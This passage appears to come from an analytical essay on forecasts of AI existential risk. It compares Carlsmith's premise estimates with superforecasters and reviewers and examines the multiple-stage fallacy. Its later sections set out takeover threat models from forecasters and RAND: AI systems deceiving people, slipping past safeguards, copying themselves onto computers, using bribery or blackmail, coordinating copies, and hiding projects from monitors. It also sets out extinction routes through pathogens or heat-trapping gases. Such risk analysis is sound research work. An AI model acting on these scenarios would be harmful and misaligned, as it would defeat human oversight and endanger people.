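How much of the gap falls on high-impact failures and how much on disempowerment is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the $1 trillion threshold. If Carlsmith had set the threshold at $100 billion, more futures would pass it, so everyone would give high-impact failures a higher probability. They would also give disempowerment a lower one, because the added futures would be milder. For a consistent forecaster, the chance of getting through both steps would stay the same. Carlsmith puts that chance at 26% and the panel at 1.25%, a factor of 21. The sturdier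 result is that the two sides disagree about what happens after people have built dangerous systems that look safe enough to use, and mostly about whether people would regain control.

In a note dated May 2022, before the panel began, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. His new estimate is at least ten times the panel's direct estimate, up from five times. The note gives no new numbers for the separate premises, so nobody can repeat the premise-by-premise comparison with his later view. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to work on the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he still puts the chance that advanced AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits, and describes himself as substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at the company.

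### AI experts inside the panel

The published individual answers come from the first round, when the forecasters worked alone. Readers can use them to compare the ten superforecasters listed as AI experts with the eleven who were not.

| Premise | AI experts' median | Non-experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
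| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |

The AI experts were more worried about alignment but thought it far less likely that misaligned systems would do $1 trillion of damage. One of them was certain that alignment would be difficult in Carlsmith's sense but put the chance of high-impact failures at 1 in 100,000. The non-experts gave the same medians as Carlsmith for alignment difficulty and catastrophe.

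The panel as a whole differs from Carlsmith mainly on disempowerment, but its AI experts differ from him mostly on other premises. Disempowerment accounts for about 70% of the downward gap with Carlsmith among the non-experts, but only about a quarter among the AI experts. High-impact failures and catastrophe each account for more than a third of the AI experts' gap.

With groups this small, one or two people can shift a median a long way. The AI experts' median of 13.5% for high-impact failures is the midpoint between one forecaster's 7% and another's 20%. Across the whole panel, answers ranged from 5% to 91.5% on timelines and from zero to 70% on disempowerment. A few replies were hard to interpret. One AI expert gave two sets of forecasts for two meanings of "strategic awareness", which Carlsmith averaged, and one non-expert wrote that the risk from the whole argument was either 20% or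 around zero.

### What the report's other reviewers thought

So far the comparison is between a group and one man, who might just be unusually pessimistic about the later premises. Open Philanthropy had also asked researchers and academics to review the report. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains twelve of these reviews, most published in December 2021 and two in the next two years. The reviewers answered nearly the same survey as the superforecasters.

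| Premise | Reviewers' median | Lowest and highest | Panel, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 70% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 57.5% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 50% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 85% | under 0.1% to 98% | 40% |
| All six, estimated directly | 2.75% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

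Between ten and twelve people answered each question. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, merged several premises, so he is counted only in the first and last rows.

The reviewers' median for high-impact failures is the same as Carlsmith's, and their median for disempowerment is higher, so his estimates for these later premises were not unusually high. Of the 11 reviewers who answered, 7 gave disempowerment at least 50%, compared with 2 of the 21 superforecasters in the first round. If anything, Carlsmith was unusual on alignment difficulty, where he was more optimistic than both the reviewers and the panel. With the reviewers' medians in place of Carlsmith's numbers, disempowerment accounts for 57% of the downward gap, up from 53%.

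The reviewers' overall estimates, though, are much closer to the panel's than their answers on disempowerment would suggest. The more sceptical reviewers reached low totals by doubting different things:

- Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, reached 0.4% mainly through timelines (30%) and alignment difficulty (15%). He thought it might be easy in practice to train systems that don't seek power.
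- Leopold Aschenbrenner reached 0.5% with timelines at 25%, disempowerment at 20% and catastrophe at 50%.
- David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave timelines only 10%, but put high-impact failures at 95% and disempowerment at 75%. His total was 2%. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals before they could build an APS system at all.
- An anonymous software engineer also reached 2%, with high-impact failures at 10% and disempowerment at 90%.

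The lowest total, 0.00002%, came from a philosopher who put alignment difficulty at 0.1% and disempowerment at 0.5%. Only two of these five sceptics gave disempowerment at most half the probability Carlsmith did. A low total is therefore poor evidence of which premise someone doubts. Rohin Shah did the same exercise in the *Alignment Newsletter* without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, then decided that about 4% was better because his probability for high-impact failures had been too low. He attributed the remaining difference from Carlsmith mostly to his greater optimism about remedies.

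At the other end, Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls 5% much too low. He gave timelines 85%, then 95% to a premise like alignment difficulty, then 95% to existential catastrophe once people had deployed such systems. Part of his reason, which bears on the two premises the panel doubts most, is that he thinks there is only a narrow band of ability in which an AI could do enormous damage and people could still stop it. If he is right, a world that has suffered a trillion-dollar failure has probably almost lost control already, and 5% for disempowerment is far too low. With a wide band, people might live through several such failures and learn from each, which is closer to what Carlsmith thinks could happen when AI improves slowly.

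Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, put disempowerment at 95% and the whole argument at 65%. Eli Lifland put them at 80% and 30%. Lifland belongs to the forecasting team Samotsvety, so people with strong forecasting backgrounds don't always arrive at estimates like the panel's.

The reviewers are not a representative sample of people who know about AI. Open Philanthropy chose them, and they include several philosophers and people who already worked on AI risk. Carlsmith similarly says that the people he talks to most about these questions are heavily selected for being worried about them. Most of the reviews also predate the panel's final update by more than a year. Still, the panel's combined probability was double Carlsmith's for the first three premises and nearly fifty times lower for the last three, and the reviews show that this pattern was unusual even among careful readers of the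 same report.

### Whether losing control would be a catastrophe

Unlike the other premises, the last one requires forecasters to judge how bad it would be if AI systems permanently took control from nearly everyone. A forecaster who thinks those systems would build a good world could accept every earlier premise and still give this one a low probability.

One route to that view is the belief that any sufficiently intelligent mind will come to want what is truly good. Carlsmith finds this unconvincing. If a programmer builds an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing, but won't make it want to win. He takes more seriously the possibility that the AI systems might be conscious and lead happy lives, or might share some human values even though they ignored human wishes. Aschenbrenner gave the premise 50%, partly because he expected the systems' values to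 be only slightly wrong, and possibly better than people's. The philosopher Christian Tarsney gave it 80%, because in some of these futures humans perhaps should have handed over power but refused. Carlsmith replies in effect that sharing power with AI may eventually be right, but that people should choose to do it knowingly. He admits that he hadn't thought much about this premise.

The definition also leaves room for disagreement, so two forecasters could predict exactly the same events and still answer 5% and 95%. Ord allows "humanity" to include new kinds of moral agents that people create, so a flourishing civilisation of AI systems might count as humanity doing well. He also leaves open exactly how to measure humanity's potential. Carlsmith considers using the expected value of the future, but then discovering that the universe is smaller than astronomers thought could count as an existential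 catastrophe.

That kind of disagreement seems to explain the panel's first-round answers. Nine of the 21 forecasters gave the premise at least 95%, eight gave it 20% or less, and four were in between. In a group split like that, almost nobody's answer is near a median of 76.5% or 40%. A few forecasters moving from the high group to the low one, or a few newcomers joining the low one, could account for the whole drop between the two rounds.

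Some of the low answers may have been mistakes. One AI expert on the panel gave the last premise, catastrophe, 10% and the whole argument 15%, but the probability of all six premises together can't be higher than the probability of the last one given the other five. That forecaster probably didn't assume the earlier premises when answering the last. An anonymous computer scientist among the other reviewers, who put the last premise far below 0.1%, may have misread it in the same way.

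Carlsmith sees the ethical side of the question as an extra reason not to adopt the panel's 40%. That seems right for the part about values, since no event could show whether a world run by AI is worth less than one run by people. But what AI systems would do with their power is a factual question that a good forecaster might help answer.

Readers who would rather decide for themselves whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe can stop the chain at disempowerment. Carlsmith's probability of getting that far is 5.4% and the panel's is 0.52%, still a tenfold gap. Among the premises to which the panel gives lower probabilities than Carlsmith, the disempowerment premise alone accounts for about two thirds of the reduction.

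## Why multiplying stages and asking directly give different answers

The Good Judgment panel's May 2023 medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but its direct estimate for the whole argument was 1%. The panel also put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070, which differs from the other figures because it answers a different question. The gap between 0.2% and 1% is harder to explain, since both figures cover the same six premises and the same deadline.

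The panel thought AGI by 2070 was 40% likely. Multiplying that by 6% gives roughly a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and that losing control of it ruins humanity's future by 2200. Someone could consistently believe both this figure and the 1% figure, because the 2.4% covers another 130 years. It also includes disasters that Carlsmith's premises leave out, such as one in which alignment turns out to be easy but a developer blunders anyway.

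### Medians don't multiply

Part of the gap between 0.2% and 1% may come from the order of the arithmetic. Take three invented forecasters and a chain of two steps:

| Forecaster | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Own product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Gil | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Hana | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 8% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 1%, although two of the three forecasters think the risk is 8%. If Hana changes both her answers to 80%, both medians become 80% and their product rises to 64%, while the median of the three forecasters' products is still 8%. The product of the medians can therefore be far too low or far too high as a summary of what the group believes, even if no forecaster makes a mistake.

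In the panel's first round, in September 2022, the median answers for each premise multiply to 0.9%. For the 20 of 21 forecasters who gave a number for every premise, multiplying each person's answers and then taking the median gives 0.14%. The product of the medians was three times the panel's direct estimate of 0.3% in that round, but by May 2023 it was a fifth of the direct estimate. Carlsmith published individual answers only for the first round, so outsiders can't tell whether taking medians explains some or all of the later gap.

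A similar problem arises when one person is unsure about the size of a risk. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that the spread of someone's estimates matters much more than people have understood, and concludes that readers should move towards the lower end of their beliefs and that funders should spend more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. The advice to funders is easier to accept than the advice to readers. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 51% probably lives in a low-risk world, but the chance of catastrophe on those beliefs is still the weighted average, 6%.

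### What the panel's direct estimates were

Carlsmith knew that a chain of premises might push people towards low totals, so the survey asked each superforecaster whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction (*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*).

Eighteen of the 21 panel members gave probabilities for all six premises and for the whole argument. For 13 of them, the overall figure matches the product of their premise estimates, allowing for rounding. That many matches would be unlikely if they had estimated the total separately, so most of the 18 probably just multiplied. The panel's figure of 0.3% is therefore a poor check on the method, because any bias in the premise estimates would have carried over into it.

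The five exceptions don't all differ in the same direction. One non-expert gave a direct estimate of 5% against a product of 2.8%, and another gave 12% against 16%. The third is an AI expert whose two sets of answers Carlsmith averaged, and multiplying averaged stage estimates doesn't generally give the averaged overall estimate. The other two, also AI experts, gave direct estimates far above their products, at 5% against 0.007% and 15% against 0.4%, probably because they answered the last premise without assuming the earlier ones.

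### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forgetting the earlier steps matters most when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are very hard to control. Each of six steps towards disaster has an 80% chance of following the one before if they are, and a 10% chance if they aren't. Someone who considers each step separately will give it the average, 45%, and multiplying six of these together gives 0.8%. The right answer is 13%, about sixteen times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which AI is hard to control. After five steps have happened, a forecaster should be almost certain that AI is hard to control and give the sixth step 80%.

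Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains it with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

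Silver might still have been right to start with a low number, as Arbital accepts. His mistake was more likely in the later stages. Anyone who had watched Trump get through four stages would have learned that he was a stronger candidate than they had thought, and Silver's figures for stages five and six should have already taken that into account. This is hard even for people who know they should do it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. The sixth stage, a convention fight, also turned out to be unnecessary because Trump won enough delegates in the fifth.

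Yudkowsky's other complaint is that people avoid probabilities near 0% and 100%. If every answer is too close to 50%, a longer list of stages gives a lower final probability, and a motivated sceptic can always add another stage. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calculates that six steps at about 50% each give 1 in 64, or roughly 1.5%, while three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's report uses six premises, which an appendix compresses into three, and his 5% estimate falls between 1.5% and 12.5%. Soares therefore worries that the 5% mostly reflects the format. He found a slight effect of this kind in his own answers, which multiplied to 77% with three premises and 69% when he quickly filled in all six.

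A preference for middling numbers can't explain the superforecasters' low total, though. Six answers of 50% would multiply to more than seven times the superforecasters' result, and their 5% for disempowerment is not a middling answer. If the fallacy affected them, it was probably through weak conditioning, because they didn't fully imagine a world in which AI systems had just done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith was unsure about his own answer on disempowerment and told Soares he had been thinking about revising it to allow for a closer link between a trillion dollars of damage and people losing control for good.

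### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky advises against multiplying stages at all. Carlsmith replies that some claims do require many separate things to happen, and that these should be broken up and multiplied. His example is a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. When several steps share a cause, he suggests making that cause a premise. For Trump, it might be that he was a very effective campaigner. Carlsmith finds fewer such links between the steps for AI, since the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with when the technology arrives.

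Direct estimates have their own bias. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* uses the example of Kamala Harris becoming president, which can't be less likely than Joe Biden being removed from office *and* Harris becoming president, because removal is only one way it could happen. Yet a detailed story often seems more believable than a bare claim, and people usually present AI takeover as a detailed story. Splitting that story into stages makes people consider each event it requires.

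Many forecasters break questions into steps. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* calls decomposition a major part of forecasting that can limit biases when done well, and niplav (2024) argues that it works surprisingly well despite good arguments against it. A forecaster commenting under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post in which Carlsmith first shared his report, said it helps in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, and going through the steps lowers their estimates. But that forecaster could remember using at most four steps, and geopolitical questions resolve soon enough for people to learn from their mistakes. It's much less clear that the correction helps with six steps and a deadline in 2070.

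Rob Bensinger, commenting under the same post, objected to the total. If catastrophe is coming, he argued, a careful study shouldn't end up about 94% confident that it isn't, and one that does must have a flawed method. Carlsmith replied with the example of a man called Bob, who has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions. Bob may be right this time, but other people would still be reasonable to doubt him. This answers Bensinger's general point, because a good method will sometimes give a low probability to something that then happens. Showing that 5% is too low therefore requires arguing about the premises.

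### When survival is the long list

When forecasters multiply the probabilities of the stages leading to catastrophe, they assume that humanity survives if any one stage fails to happen. Lifland, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, thinks this makes survival look too easy. He thinks humanity has to reach a state in which *nobody* will deploy a system that disempowers it, and then stay there. He compares this to a strategy board game, where good players work towards positions from which they are likely to win. He argues that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular system will take over, and make it hard to keep in mind how many developers there could be.

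The number of developers can greatly affect the overall probability. For example, if fifty developers each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of a system that nobody could then stop, the probability that at least one of them would do so is 64%. A reader who pictured one typical developer would find that figure far too high.

Soares makes a related point with a chain of conditions for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Someone trying to sound reasonable might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The same caution makes catastrophe look unlikely when the chain lists the conditions for catastrophe instead. Soares doesn't endorse these numbers, but he wants forecasters to build both chains and explain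 why the answers differ.

Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. For example, people might cope with a shorter warning, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He also thought Lifland's "win conditions" could bring in too much, such as human misuse of AI or a future that is merely disappointing. He agreed, though, that the report could say more about the need for a stable outcome. Lifland had not yet made a forecast using win conditions. His 30% was the product of his answers to Carlsmith's six premises, and his rough figure of 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI also covered routes outside those premises.

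Listing routes can have the opposite effect and make the total too high. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in ten separate ways, each with a true probability of 0.5%, for a total of 5%. A forecaster who dislikes writing such small numbers puts 3% on each and gets 30%. The total rises further if some routes overlap and the forecaster counts the same disaster twice. The forecaster who defended decomposition similarly warned that several "not-too-improbable" paths can make an outcome seem very likely. People make this mistake without any arithmetic when they call the case for AI risk "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, without giving each route's probability.

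### How much the wording matters

Asking directly about extinction also means asking for a very small probability, and the small probabilities people give depend heavily on how they are asked. Karger describes the clearest example in Rodriguez and Harris. The tournament's organisers recruited several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a survey website, and asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

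The organisers then gave the same people eight or ten examples of rare events with their true probabilities, but no new information about AI, and asked for odds instead of percentages. The median estimate for extinction from all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

The lower figures aren't necessarily better. In follow-up work, the organisers removed the least likely events from the list and found that several people picked the lowest number available. These respondents may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, in which case 1 in 30 million reflects the list more than their beliefs. AI's share of the total risk changed much less, from 40% under the original wording to 50% under the new one. Respondents seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how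 AI ranked among the dangers, but almost no idea what probability to give it.

The examples and the odds were presented together, so the result doesn't show which had the larger effect. Other research gives some reason to suspect that the examples did. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes experiments in which suiting the presentation to the decision people had to make mattered much more than whether they saw a frequency or a probability. It also reports that studies disagree about which format people understand better. But those experiments were about understanding someone else's forecast, which is easier than estimating the probability of human extinction.

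When Karger gave the interview in 2024, nobody had tried the test on superforecasters or experts. He suspects that even clever people are badly calibrated on low probabilities. His example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction and then put the chance at about 15%.

Staged questions partly avoid this problem. A forecaster can reach a total of 0.5% without writing down a probability below 5%, and so stays closer to the range where forecasters have had practice and feedback. But staged questions also raise the risk that forecasters won't fully condition each stage on the earlier ones. Researchers can at least test ways of asking for small probabilities on questions with known answers, such as the chance that lightning will kill someone. Pavel Atanasov, who works with FRI, was running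 such an experiment in 2024. In early results from a few hundred people, some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others.

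## Why superforecasters doubt that AI would defeat human resistance

The Good Judgment panel gave permanent disempowerment only a 5% chance, even assuming that AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. In FRI's 2023 collaboration, eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, explained in detail why they expected people to keep control. Rosenberg and colleagues published the sceptics' arguments under invented first names, with replies from the concerned participants.

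When FRI asked for the best arguments on each side, the sceptics most often said that extinction would take many separate steps, any of which could fail. They also argued that killing everyone is very hard, but this difficulty can't explain the panel's 5%, because AI systems could take control from people without killing many of them. The sceptics' other arguments address what would stop a takeover. They expected that people would react to early failures and that imperfect safeguards would catch most problems. They also thought software would have little physical reach and would face rival AI systems.

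### Whether early failures would bring a response

James, one of the sceptics, compares humanity to an immune system. If an AI did serious harm by 2030, it would show that AI is dangerous but also provoke a reaction, so the harm alone wouldn't raise James's estimate. James also describes a "warning paradox", in which people work harder on the problem the more safety researchers worry about it. The researchers' high forecasts are therefore part of the reason James's is low.

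Events during the collaboration gave this some support. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates that spring, and three said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason.

Riley, a concerned participant, replies that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that fear of nuclear war and climate change has not produced adequate policies on either. Companies also have a reason to continue despite the risk. A firm might see a 1% chance that its system causes a catastrophe and a 20% chance that it makes the owners enormously rich. The owners would keep the wealth, while everyone would share the catastrophe, so the gamble may look good to them even if it looks terrible to everyone else. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), published in *Science*,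 also calls society's response too weak, despite some promising first steps.

Even a government that wanted to act might not know whom to act against. In one exercise in *Infinite Potential*, a series run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

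Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants how their forecasts would change if, by 2030, AIs had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. The median sceptic gave this a 0.2% chance. If it happened, the sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, which would still leave them almost 99% confident that humanity would avoid one.

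The concerned participants disagreed about what such events would mean. Of the seven who considered the question at length, three would become more worried and four less, and their estimates afterwards ranged from 6% to 90%. Some evidently thought a visible disaster would finally make people act, while others thought it would mean people were already losing control.

The human response that James compares to an immune system also needs time to work, and it would have little time if Soares is right that little separates great damage from loss of control. The sceptics mostly expected slow change, which partly explains their confidence in the response.

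### Safeguards that don't have to be perfect

James also thinks AI experts underrate safeguards that are very good but not perfect. Arithmetic can support this. If a dangerous action has to get past three independent checks and each misses one attempt in ten, only one attempt in a thousand gets through. But in a thousand attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. And if all three checks have the same blind spot, a system that finds it will get past all of them.

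Another sceptic, Dean, argued that AI systems would be caught deceiving people well before they became good at it. Dean also expected deceptive systems to perform worse than honest ones, because deception takes effort. Two years later, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer noted that developers had already observed AI with the capacity for scheming and deception. This partly supports Dean, since the developers did notice, though they may have missed other cases.

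Stella, on the concerned side, thinks safeguards of this kind miss the main problem. She expects that someone will eventually build a very capable system with an open-ended goal and few restrictions. Other systems won't be able to stop it if they are safe only because their makers have limited what they can do. James proposes building AIs that look for misaligned AIs, and other AIs to check those. That could work, but these AIs would have to be both powerful and trustworthy, and building such systems is the original alignment problem.

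On a recorded call, a concerned participant named Wesley pressed the sceptic Blake on whether existing safeguards were good enough or people would invent better ones in time. Blake thought the existing ones looked inadequate, didn't know whether better ones would arrive, and guessed that the result would be haphazard and partly effective. Wesley couldn't see how that led to a risk of one in a thousand.

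The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for a huge number of outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley then rightly asked why nearly all of those outcomes should be good for people. Neither had an argument that should have convinced the other. Blake could point out that humanity has survived many unforeseen events, and Wesley could reply that none involved something more capable than humans.

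### Getting things done in the physical world

Several sceptics doubted that software could do much without a body. Ash, who knew how hard it is to keep machines running, doubted most extinction scenarios unless robotics advanced enormously. Others cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often harder for machines than tasks people find difficult, such as chess.

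The concerned side replies that an AI can get people to act for it. Quentin suggests bribery and blackmail, and adds that a government might misuse an AI system and then lose control of it. Vincent describes a system that is worse than humans at moving around but very good at finding unknown flaws in software. It could break into computers and copy itself onto them, then order biological materials from commercial laboratories or trick people into sending them.

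This is a good answer to the claim that a takeover would need robots, but a weaker answer to the claim that extinction would. An AI that had killed everyone would have nobody left to repair power stations or make computer chips. Vermeer lists the ability to operate without human support among the things an AI would need to cause extinction, because the AI would still have work to do after society began to collapse. Until robots can run an industrial economy, an AI trying to keep operating has a strong reason to keep many people alive. That makes a quick extinction less likely, but it doesn't protect people from losing control.

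### Rival AI systems

Other capable AI systems would exist alongside a rogue one. Ike, a sceptic, expects people to defend themselves with AIs nearly as capable as the one attacking them. Kim thinks AI systems concerned with their own survival would want to prevent anyone from building deadlier ones. Stella, who is on the other side of the debate, gave perhaps the best version of this argument. If AI improves gradually, a superintelligent system might fail to break into military computers because many slightly weaker systems have an interest in keeping it out. Those systems might also prefer to uphold existing laws and markets, which let them trade and settle disputes without fighting.

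The argument holds only if the other AI systems side with people, or at least oppose the attacker. They might instead make a deal with it, or they might be copies of it, since a company that trains a model can run many copies. If the model has a harmful goal, all its copies may share that goal, and they could work together more easily than competing governments can.

Ume, a concerned participant, argues that people tend to imagine one plan at a time and look for its flaw, but a superintelligence with enough computers could try a hundred plans at once. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one succeeded. The sceptics could fairly object that the plans wouldn't be independent. Detecting one would put people on guard against the rest, so trying a hundred would be much better than trying one only if they all started before anyone noticed.

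### Why killing everyone is hard, and why an AI might not try

People live almost everywhere. Claire mentions Iqaluit, the capital of Nunavut in Canada, which has nearly 10,000 inhabitants and can be reached only by air or sea. Ike points to Papua New Guinea, where by his figures more than seven million people live by subsistence farming in the countryside. A disaster that destroyed every large city might hardly affect them.

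The definitions of extinction and existential catastrophe make the task even harder. If a plague killed 99.99% of eight billion people, 800,000 would survive. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, so a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of people. The collaboration's definition of existential catastrophe also included a population that stayed below a million for a million years. But if the 800,000 survivors increased by 1% a year, they would pass a million in 23 years.

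An AI's motive to exterminate people matters as much as its ability to do so. Blake compared the task to hunting down every cockroach on Earth and asked who would go to the trouble. Kim argued that a more powerful AI would have less need to exterminate people, while a weaker one would be more likely to fail if it tried. If so, most attempts would come from systems too weak to succeed.

The concerned participants replied that a powerful AI might need only a small share of its resources to cause human extinction. Pascal asked Flint, a sceptic, whether it would make a difference if an AI could do it with less than 0.1% of its resources, and Flint agreed that it would. Pascal then tried to work out when that might be true. If AI raised world output by 15% a year for 30 years, the economy would be 66 times as large, and Pascal thought causing extinction would probably still take more than 0.1%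 of it, unless the AI invented some radically new technology. At 30% a year, the economy would be about 2,600 times as large, and 0.1% of it would be more than twice the size of today's economy. Pascal thought this would fairly likely be enough to cause extinction.

Others argued that an AI might kill people without setting out to. An AI expanding its industry could use up land, energy and materials that people need, much as humans have wiped out many species by taking over their habitats. Kim's tension does not apply to this argument, because the most powerful systems would also use the most resources.

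Forecasters who called extinction "hard" sometimes seem to have meant that it would be slow. Blake remarked that an extinction could begin this century while most people were still alive in 2100. On another forecasting platform, Blake had put extinction by 2200 at 4%, compared with about 0.1% by 2100 in the collaboration. The two questions may have been worded differently, but the forty-fold difference suggests that Blake was more confident that people would avoid defeat until 2100 than that they would eventually win.

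### How much of the gap this explains

The two sides also disagree substantially about disasters that leave many people alive, so they don't differ mainly over how hard it is to kill the last survivors. The next table compares each group's median for a disaster that kills a large part of humanity by 2100 with its median for extinction or existential catastrophe.

| AI causes, by 2100 | Less worried group | More worried group | Ratio |
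|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: over 10% of people die | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Tournament: extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| *Extinction ÷ over 10% die* | 18% | 25% | 1.4 |
| Collaboration: over 60% of people die | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Collaboration: existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| *Existential catastrophe ÷ over 60% die* | 12% | 63% | 5.2 |

In the tournament, about five sixths of the disagreement over extinction, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from forecasts of whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity. The rest comes from differences over how likely a catastrophe of that size is to end in extinction.

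The last step matters more among the collaboration's participants, who were chosen for their opposing views. It accounts for a factor of 5.2, or about a third of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The rest is a 32-fold disagreement over whether AI will kill most people. If the sceptics had kept their 1% for that but adopted the concerned group's 63% for the last step, their risk of existential catastrophe would have risen only to 0.6%. If they had kept their 12% for the last step but adopted the concerned group's 32% for AI killing most people, it would have risen to 3.8%.

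These ratios are only suggestive, because dividing medians can mislead just as multiplying them can. Suppose three forecasters give catastrophe probabilities of 1%, 2% and 20%, and extinction probabilities of 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.4%, respectively. Dividing the median for extinction (0.4%) by the median for catastrophe (2%) implies that one catastrophe in five leads to extinction. But the forecasters' own ratios are 90%, 1% and 2%, so the median ratio is 2%, or one in fifty.

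The sceptics disagreed about how much less likely extinction was than a disaster that killed most people. Dean gave a 2.1% chance that AI would kill over 60% of people and a 1.5% chance that it would kill over 99.99%, so Dean thought a disaster that killed over 60% would usually kill almost everyone. Hank thought 60% dying was four or five times as likely as extinction, and Blake thought it was about fifteen times as likely. The difficulty of killing everyone was an important reason for Blake's low estimate but hardly affected Dean's.

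In the collaboration, the ratio isn't a proper conditional probability, because the question about 60% of humans dying required the deaths to happen within five years. An AI that slowly made people infertile could cause extinction without meeting that condition. The two groups may also have pictured different disasters. Several sceptics were thinking of people using AI to make a virus or fight a war. Dean noted that humans might want to kill 60% of other humans but probably not all of them. A low ratio could therefore mean that the attackers wouldn't want to kill everyone, even if they could.

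A survey of the same participants suggests that the two groups disagreed most about whether an AI would itself decide to kill everyone and succeed. The concerned group's median probability for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a ratio of 600. For people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, a ratio of 17. The groups were fairly close on whether AI would cut the population by more than half without causing extinction, with medians of 5% and 1%.

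### RAND's study of three ways to cause extinction

In 2025, Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They tested this hypothesis on nuclear war, disease and climate change.

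If an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, billions of people might die, but some would probably survive and could rebuild. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs, and the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland.

The team found disease a more plausible route. It concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread them quickly around the world. The main obstacle, which Claire and Ike had raised, was that isolated communities would cut themselves off and the AI would have to reach them in some other way.

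Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual output of plastic, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people.

That last route avoids the problem of scattered populations, since the heat would reach Iqaluit and Papua New Guinea as well as the cities. But it would work only if nobody stopped the factories. An AI would have to hide a huge industrial project from international monitors, or gain enough power that it no longer needed to hide. The sceptics' better argument against this scenario is that people would notice and respond.

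According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to carry out any of these plans: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep going without people. Someone might plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. Scientific American ran the article with the message that wiping people out "wouldn't be that easy". That is fair, but researchers who began as sceptics could not rule out two of the three routes. The study gives no probability, so it doesn't show whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth, but it makes an estimate near zero hard to defend on physical grounds alone.

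### Losing control without mass death

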